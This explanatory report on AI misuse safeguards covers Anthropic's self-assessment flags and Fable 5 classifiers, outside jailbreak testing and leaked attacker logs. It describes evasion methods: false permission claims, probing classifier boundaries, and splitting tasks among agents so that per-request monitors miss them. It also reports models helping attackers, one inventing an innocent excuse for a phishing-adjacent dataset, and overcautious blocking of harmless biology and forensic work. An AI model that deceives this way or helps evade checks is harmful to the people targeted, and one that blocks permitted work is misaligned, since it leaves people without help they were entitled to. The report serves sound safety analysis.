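Wrong flags also tend to cluster, since someone who tests software for security holes all day may get a dozen of them. For such customers, an administrator can add a note to the assessment instruction listing the systems they have permission to test. 凤凰网 reports that Claude then stops flagging work on those systems but still flags attacks on others. A developer would normally have to retrain a classifier, or build an exception around it, to get the same result.

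So far, this process has found the kind of bulk misuse it is suited to catching. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. In one case described by 凤凰网, one API customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent evidence to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. In September, flags led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to write scripts for scams that win victims' trust and then steal their money. Other flags concerned attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train rival models.

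These finds are good evidence that self-assessment adds something to Anthropic's other safeguards. They do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how much misuse escaped every method. The user already has the answer by the time somebody reads a flag, so flagging does not lower the attack success rate for that request. It can help Anthropic stop later requests from the same account, which matters a great deal for scams but much less for someone who needs one set of instructions for a weapon. Anthropic therefore still needs classifiers that block answers on the most dangerous topics.

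The effect of a flag depends on what people do with it. Anthropic's report on misuse describes disrupting the activity, strengthening safeguards and sharing intelligence with authorities and other companies. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* also describes slower responses to harmful outputs, such as changing training rewards or the system prompts of deployed models.

All of this requires a record of the flag and usually of the conversation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where the record was missing. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so Anthropic had to run Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent in the raw transcripts. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but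 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A separate review like this costs more, but a developer can run it months later, with a newer model and a better instruction.

Anthropic has agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations, so it cannot review those conversations in that way. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that the company opened a public beta for these customers in November. The beta flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

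## Wrongly blocked requests: the classifiers around Claude Fable 5

When a classifier wrongly blocks an answer, the user goes without it, whereas a wrong flag from self-assessment may take up some of Anthropic's staff time but doesn't stop the user from getting the answer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that it had deliberately made stricter than it wanted, and spent the following months adjusting them.

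### The launch in June 2026

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the system sends the request to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and notifies the user. API developers instead get a refusal with a reason, unless they set up a handover themselves.

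The cybersecurity safeguard is a cascade of a probe and a larger classifier, modelled on Cunningham and colleagues' design. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but under the new biology safeguard, Fable 5 handed over most requests related to biology or chemistry. The company worried that well-resourced groups could use the model for dangerous research, because it had become good at practical scientific work. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than specialised models did, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

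According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic released the model without waiting, so people who never ask about biology got it sooner, but biologists got a weaker model.

The broad classifiers flagged some harmless questions. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the writer says he or she asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and was moved to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 soon answered the same question normally. *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests also stopped some users' sessions mid-task.

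The safeguards also disrupted some benchmark evaluations. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model, and that the handover rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. Anthropic had the same difficulty with AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Fable 5 scored zero on every task in which its safeguards intervened, and 17.1% overall, compared with 26.9% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic does not report how many tasks were affected, so it is unclear how much of the gap the safeguards explain.

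### Five per cent of sessions

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Cunningham and colleagues' newest system refused, because a session can contain many queries.

Suppose every session has 20 queries and 5% of sessions include at least one handover. The share of queries handed over could then be anywhere from 0.25%, if each of those sessions has just one handover, to 5%, if the system hands over every query in them. It could be lower still if sessions were longer, as they often are when a model works on a programming task by itself.

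ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in Google's browser engine, shows how much flag rates per session and per turn can differ. Anthropic ran 410 attempts, and Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns. That is over 99% of sessions, but only about one turn in 27 up to the first flag. The safeguards detected this undisguised task well, though the model had usually done some work before they flagged it.

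The 5% also includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is an average over all users, so a virologist might see a handover in nearly every session and someone who uses Fable 5 to plan holidays might never see one.

### The safety margin

Many of the wrong flags were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company chooses to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

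A classifier with a score from 0 to 100 can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose it reads 10,000 requests about computer security, 100 of them harmful, and blocks every request that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold widens the margin. These are invented results for three thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 110 | 15 |
| 40 | 350 | 5 |
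| 20 | 1,200 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 stops ten more harmful requests and blocks 240 more harmless ones, or 24 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again, to 20, stops only four more harmful requests and blocks another 850 harmless ones, or over 200 for each. Most of the extra requests blocked by a wide margin are harmless, so the number of wrongly blocked requests rises quickly. A wide margin may still be worthwhile if one missed request could contribute to a catastrophe.

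The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 70 to 55, the request gets past a threshold of 60 but not one of 40. A weak jailbreak may therefore only unblock requests that the classifier was blocking out of caution. Anthropic places the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block:

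| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes within the margin |

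A "dual use" request can serve either an attacker or a defender. For example, companies hire penetration testers to break into their own systems. This work is legitimate, but the classifiers are meant to block it. Anthropic's later counts of false positives cover only uses that the classifier is not meant to block, so they leave out penetration testers' blocked requests.

### A safeguard that users could not see

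Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the model's 319-page system card, not in the launch announcement. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original wording, which Anthropic replaced two days after the launch. If a request seemed aimed at developing a frontier language model, such as a request for help with training infrastructure, Fable 5 would still answer. But the system would make the answer less useful without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

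The company said it was concerned that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the least likely to follow those terms.

AI researchers reacted angrily within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects some of the criticism. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy appalling. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. He argued that this would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the frontier from advancing.

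On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making the wrong tradeoff and announced that it would make the safeguard visible and hand these requests to Opus 4.8 as well. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one, by the company's account, can have a narrower target and very few false positives.

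This argument has some force. An attacker can see from a visible block that an attempt has failed, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that got past Anthropic's exchange classifier, relies on knowing which prompts the classifier flags. Quietly giving worse answers would hide that information. If attackers can find the boundary between flagged and allowed prompts, the developer needs a wide margin around it, which means blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false positives, at least at first.

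The objections are also strong. A user who gets a poor answer from such a system cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or held back, and this doubt affects many more people than the 0.03%. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes its writer's friends in AI safety research, who hesitated to use Fable 5 because they could not tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard. Users also cannot report wrong flags that they never see, so Anthropic would lose the kind of feedback that helped it improve earlier classifiers. Nobody outside the company would notice if the safeguard gradually covered more topics.

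The same essay asks why Anthropic did not use hidden changes against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater, if such changes resist jailbreaks better. Readers disagreed about whether hidden changes would work. One expected a determined state to learn to recognise the weakened answers, but another doubted this because the state would have no full-strength answers to compare them with.

A developer can detect misuse secretly without secretly altering answers. Anthropic's self-assessment also keeps its flags hidden from users, so attackers get no feedback, but it leaves the answers unchanged. Most of the complaints about Fable 5 would not apply to such a safeguard. It would not have stopped a rival from getting help, though Anthropic could have closed the rival's account later.

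After the reversal, one reader of the essay reported a handover to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader said that Opus 4.8's work was good and that they would not have noticed the switch without being told. The safeguard had apparently caught harmless work, as Anthropic had predicted, but the reader could report it because the switch was visible.

Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of restrictions. In a note added to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but thought the change did not fully restore trust.

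### The July classifier

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

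Anthropic argues that this gave an attacker nothing new. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it asked to write the demonstration succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. By this account, the researchers had got only as far as the safety margin.

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on a new classifier to target the reported behaviour, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how much more often.

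The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence about new or adapted ones. If Anthropic is right that the original finding was harmless, the update prevented little direct harm and burdened every programmer who used the model. But the alternative at the time may have been to extend the suspension, which kept everybody from using Fable 5.

### Fewer biology handovers in August

In early August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguard. It rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related handovers fell by about 85% across its products.

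The change mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means or what might cause a symptom. Healthcare professionals could also get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

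No published figure shows how the change affected detection of harmful requests. Anthropic reports only that it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Detection figures matter because a large fall in handovers can come from a better classifier, a narrower margin or both. In the invented example above, moving the threshold from 20 back to 60 would cut flags from 1,299 to 195, also an 85% drop, without improving the classifier. It would also raise missed harmful requests from 1 to 15.

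The retraining probably improved the classifier, since examples generated from rules describing harmless content had also helped Sharma and colleagues' classifiers. But Anthropic also says the classifier now allows borderline requests it used to block, so it may now miss some harmful requests it would have caught before. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publish both detection rates.

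In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the fall in all biology-related handovers. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its later announcement of the next version, describes it as the fall in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two figures would match only if nearly all handovers had come from such requests, or if the other handovers had fallen by the same proportion.

### Cybersecurity in Fable 5.1

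With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the cybersecurity safeguard and told users of Claude Code, its programming agent, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. The same announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different quantity.

Part of the reduction came from a change in policy. Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. A classifier that no longer blocks vulnerability research will intervene less often, even if it is no more accurate. The new policy also appears to permit much of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June through a jailbreak.

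Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and finding flaws in compiled programs still go to an Opus model. Anthropic says in the system card that it kept a wider margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Handover, verified access and billing

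By November 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it had three main ways to deal with the mistakes and ambiguous cases that remained.

The first, handover, reduces the harm done by each wrong flag. If Opus answers someone's question about what protein is, that person loses almost nothing, so a wide margin is easier to justify. If a handover bothers users a tenth as much as a refusal, handing over the 1,200 harmless requests blocked at the lowest threshold in the example would annoy users about as much as 120 refusals, close to the 110 at the highest threshold.

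Specialists lose more when their requests are wrongly handed to Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 achieved 40% of the goals, while Mythos 5 without safeguards achieved 78%. The same gap makes handover a safeguard, because an attacker whose request goes to Opus gets less capable help. Opus also has its own safety systems, so the request may fail there too.

After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes back. The system may then switch again, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Users who prefer to edit a flagged message and retry can turn automatic switching off. For all its Fable models, Anthropic now lists Opus 5 as the substitute for flagged requests about biology, chemistry and AI development, and Opus 4.8 for those about cybersecurity. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no substitute answer.

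Even a better classifier cannot fully separate legitimate requests from malicious ones, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send exactly the same request, and someone developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Verified access addresses this problem by checking who is asking and with what authority. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved defenders access to Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, and the company said in its announcement of Fable 5.1 that Mythos models would follow. A second programme, for the life sciences, offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. The model's other safeguards stay in place, so an approved biologist does not also get help with hacking.

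This helps only people Anthropic admits. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and the life-sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. Students and independent researchers may struggle to prove a legitimate purpose. Verification also moves some of the risk from the classifier to the approval process, since an approved person could misuse their access or lose control of their account.

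Anthropic charges for certain refusals, even when the model has produced no output, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This also costs some innocent users money. At Fable 5.1's input price of $10 per million tokens, 100,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,000, which might deter a hobbyist with a script but is unlikely to deter a government. Charging for refusals partly addresses the problem that the hidden safeguard was meant to solve, because attackers can still probe the classifier but have to pay for each attempt.

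Anthropic charges users for requests refused by its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers, including harmless ones, such as a biologist's question blocked by mistake. Users pay nothing when a cybersecurity classifier stops a request before any output. Anthropic says the classifiers in the three charged areas had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It does not publish the rates, but the ranking suggests that cybersecurity now produces the most mistakes, and that the AI-development safeguard did not have to stay especially broad once it became visible.

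Anthropic still tells Fable 5.2 users to expect frequent handovers in cybersecurity, although the model can help with routine tasks. Anthropic also advises against using the model for professional biology research.

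## Tests by outside experts and records of real misuse

Much of the evidence on deployed wrappers comes from the companies that built them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the same kind of safeguards from outside, with staff who pose as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes the results of two years of testing. The testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked, and the forbidden answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But some systems took much more work to break than others.

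### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily guarded topics. An expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the later system took over seven hours and required a new attack. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

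That ratio comes from one pair of systems, and it compares finding a known attack with inventing a new one. If someone published the seven-hour attack and the developer did not fix the weakness, the next attacker might again need only minutes.

Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gives two more comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The table shows them with the one from the report.

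| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 40 |
| Topic, on the same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Developer, among recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The choice of developer alone can make a tenfold difference, so part of the 40-fold rise may be because the institute compared systems from different developers. The press release uses the phrase "model generations", but the report does not say that the two systems came from the same company.

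In the comparison of topics, the five hours were for guarded biology questions and the ten minutes were for other harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute says that a developer may design an extra monitoring model for only one kind of misuse, which leaves other topics much easier to attack. Topics with few innocent uses are also easier to guard without blocking legitimate work. Coverage can be uneven even within a topic, and the testers found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

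### Targeted effort and more capable models

Davies attributes the gains to targeted work by the companies, such as separate classifiers around the model and extra training against jailbreaks. Davies has not seen the improvement come from more capable models recognising what an attacker is doing, although some researchers had expected this.

The evidence comes from a public competition that the institute ran with the company Gray Swan AI. The researchers compared each model's score on GPQA, the science test, with its resistance to a selection of the competition's attacks. Models with higher scores did slightly better, but the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and a better one might show a somewhat stronger relationship. Greater capability can even make a system easier to attack if it widens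 the gap between model and filter that Ball and colleagues studied.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fits Davies's explanation. The company tested the main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without most of its production safeguards and found it resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 had. But OpenAI also added activation classifiers around the new model, and it reports the cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. Some of that activity is harmless, and OpenAI offers users an easy way to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

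OpenAI put more work into the next model's own refusals. That model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the increase to new training methods. Astra is also more capable, so the two percentages alone are not enough to confirm that explanation.

### Outside tests in 2026

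In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that got past deployed classifiers. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. In 2025, the guarded biology questions had taken about as long, while other topics had taken ten minutes. This suggests that OpenAI had begun to guard seriously against hacking requests, though the tests involved different models and forbidden goals.

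OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent, citing the system card, reports that the institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the July launch, some within hours. The attacks worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected that similar ones would be found with more testing.

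FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the cost of finding an attack in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers built software that combines known jailbreak techniques and ran it against four leading models in July. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. On Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58 to find, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to find. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

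The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible. OpenAI had fixed the attacks reported before launch, and an expert can invent an attack that software built from known techniques would not produce. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, it found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks when it allowed for real expertise. The $14,000 is therefore better read as the price of one method of attack than of breaking the model.

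The same outside testers' results show some sign of progress. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reported critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which it then helped OpenAI and Anthropic reduce. A year later, the two models that withstood testing were from those companies.

The institute's newest cybersecurity results, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026), measure the models' capability with the safeguards switched off. Both models solved the institute's hardest simulated network, so the safeguards now have more capability to protect from misuse.

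### What an expert hour measures

Expert hours measure how long someone with rare skills had to work before an attack succeeded. Davies calls this a "pretty rough metric". The time depends on the tester's skill and tools, and on what counts as success. Anthropic's bounty trials had different rules, so the hours its paid attackers reported are not directly comparable with the institute's seven hours.

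At $100 an hour, ten minutes of expert work costs about $17 and seven hours costs $700. Even $700 would not deter anyone who could afford a laboratory for a weapons project. The skill required is probably a bigger obstacle, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts did.

How much misuse a stronger safeguard prevents depends on how persistent the attackers are, which a laboratory test cannot measure. Suppose 100 people want forbidden help, all as skilled as the institute's testers, and 90 of them would give up after an hour while ten would continue for a month. If a jailbreak takes ten minutes, all 100 succeed. If it takes seven hours, ten do, so a roughly 40-fold increase in time reduces misuse only tenfold. Raising the time again to 40 hours stops none of the remaining ten.

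The probability of misuse also depends on how many people try, whether the developer notices them first, and whether they can use what they get. Once one person finds a universal jailbreak and shares it, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the weakness.

Hours of expert effort are still useful for comparing safeguards, especially if the same team attacks each system under the same rules. The UK AI Security Institute also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give governments and defenders time to prepare before other developers, some without good safeguards, reach the same capability at lower cost.

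### What attackers typed

In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of a large collection of files from attackers' computers and servers. The files include prompt logs from programming tools such as Claude Code and Codex. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed them online by mistake.

Talos found that most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some users said they owned the system they were attacking, and others said the work was part of a hacking competition or bug bounty. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks.

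In one case, a user was building a system to send test emails to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the messages "phishing-adjacent". When the user claimed that the addresses came from an old service of their own, the model withdrew its objection and invented an innocent explanation for the dataset names, which pointed to other companies.

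Models did refuse in other cases, but inconsistently. One model refused to help a user, whom Talos considers a junior security tester, with an exploit against a live website until they could show written authorisation. In other sessions, the model helped with attacks on passwords after only a short claim that the user owned the site. One of these attacks tried about 1.9 million passwords without success.

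Refusals also came too late or led the user to switch models. A user who asked for a tool to test a home network's defences turned out to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, apparently for flooding other systems with traffic. The model resisted repeatedly once this became clear, but it had already written the basic tool. Another user, looking for weaknesses in cryptocurrency apps, met resistance from one model and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work.

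People in these logs got past the safeguards with a sentence, while specialists in the expert tests took hours. Much of this gap comes from the difference in topic. The longest times in the institute's tests were for biology, while the people in the logs wanted help with hacking and fraud, where the same request often has a legitimate purpose. They also needed only an answer to their immediate request, which is easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

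### Consequences for simple wrappers

The logs are somewhat encouraging for simple wrappers. If many real attackers write in ordinary language and change their requests little after a refusal, a wrapper might still stop them even if it fails against a skilled adaptive attacker. A low attack success rate in a static test would then be more relevant to everyday misuse than to weapons misuse.

A false claim of permission is difficult for any wrapper to catch because it concerns facts outside the conversation. It contains no jailbreak pattern for a detector to match. A prompted judge receives the same claim as the protected model and has no way to check it. Self-review in a fresh context removes the claim, but the reviewer must then assess the output, such as a password-testing program, with no information about who will use it.

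A developer could instruct the judge to ignore all unverified claims, but this would harm honest users. Cisco Talos also found the files of someone who appeared to be a legitimate researcher, working within the written limits of a real bug bounty, whose model had helped to document more than 40 findings. The stricter judge would block that person's requests too. Being too strict can also hinder defenders. Talos reported that in July 2026, the main cloud model used by Hugging Face refused to analyse forensic data during a break-in, which delayed the company's response. Verified access, of the kind Anthropic offers, addresses this problem more directly than a stricter classifier does.

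A second judge could help more where the conversation contradicts the claim. The conversations included the dataset names in the email case and the thousands of televisions. A judge that had not spent hours on the project might have given these details more weight, since models tend to judge their own actions leniently. Replaying both the recovered logs and legitimate sessions through a prompted judge would test this, but Talos does not report such an experiment.

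Checks on single requests would probably miss the most organised group in the logs. Its toolkit, Hephaestus, divided each operation among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole plan. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that any safeguard was triggered, and the group broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Monitoring that connects requests over time, as Anthropic does with Claude's own verdicts, is better suited to such misuse. But some attackers in the logs appear to have used stolen business accounts, so a flag might lead first to the victim. A wrapper around a commercial model also has no effect on work that an attacker has moved to an uncensored model.

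### Who leaves logs behind

Talos could study only people careless enough to expose their files. Careful attackers may use more sophisticated jailbreaks and leave no record, in which case the logs understate how often such jailbreaks are used. Hephaestus shows that the collection includes some capable groups, but not how common they are.

The logs may also make safeguards seem to fail more often than they do, because someone who succeeds may leave months of sessions, scripts and stolen data, while someone who gives up after two refusals leaves only a short log. Talos describes what happened in most cases without giving counts, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from its analysis. It also does not break the results down by model or by the safeguards in use. Some of the sessions may have had no classifier around the model, in which case their failures would be due to refusal training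 alone. The files come mostly from programming tools, so they cannot be used to infer how people seek help with biological weapons.

A model provider's records have different gaps. The provider can observe both careful and careless users, but it reports only the misuse it detects. Google Cloud describes attackers, including a group it tracks as UNC2814, who posed as security experts to get Gemini's help with vulnerability research. Both sources report that false claims about who is asking are a common tactic in cybersecurity, so the pattern is less likely to result only from how Talos found its logs.
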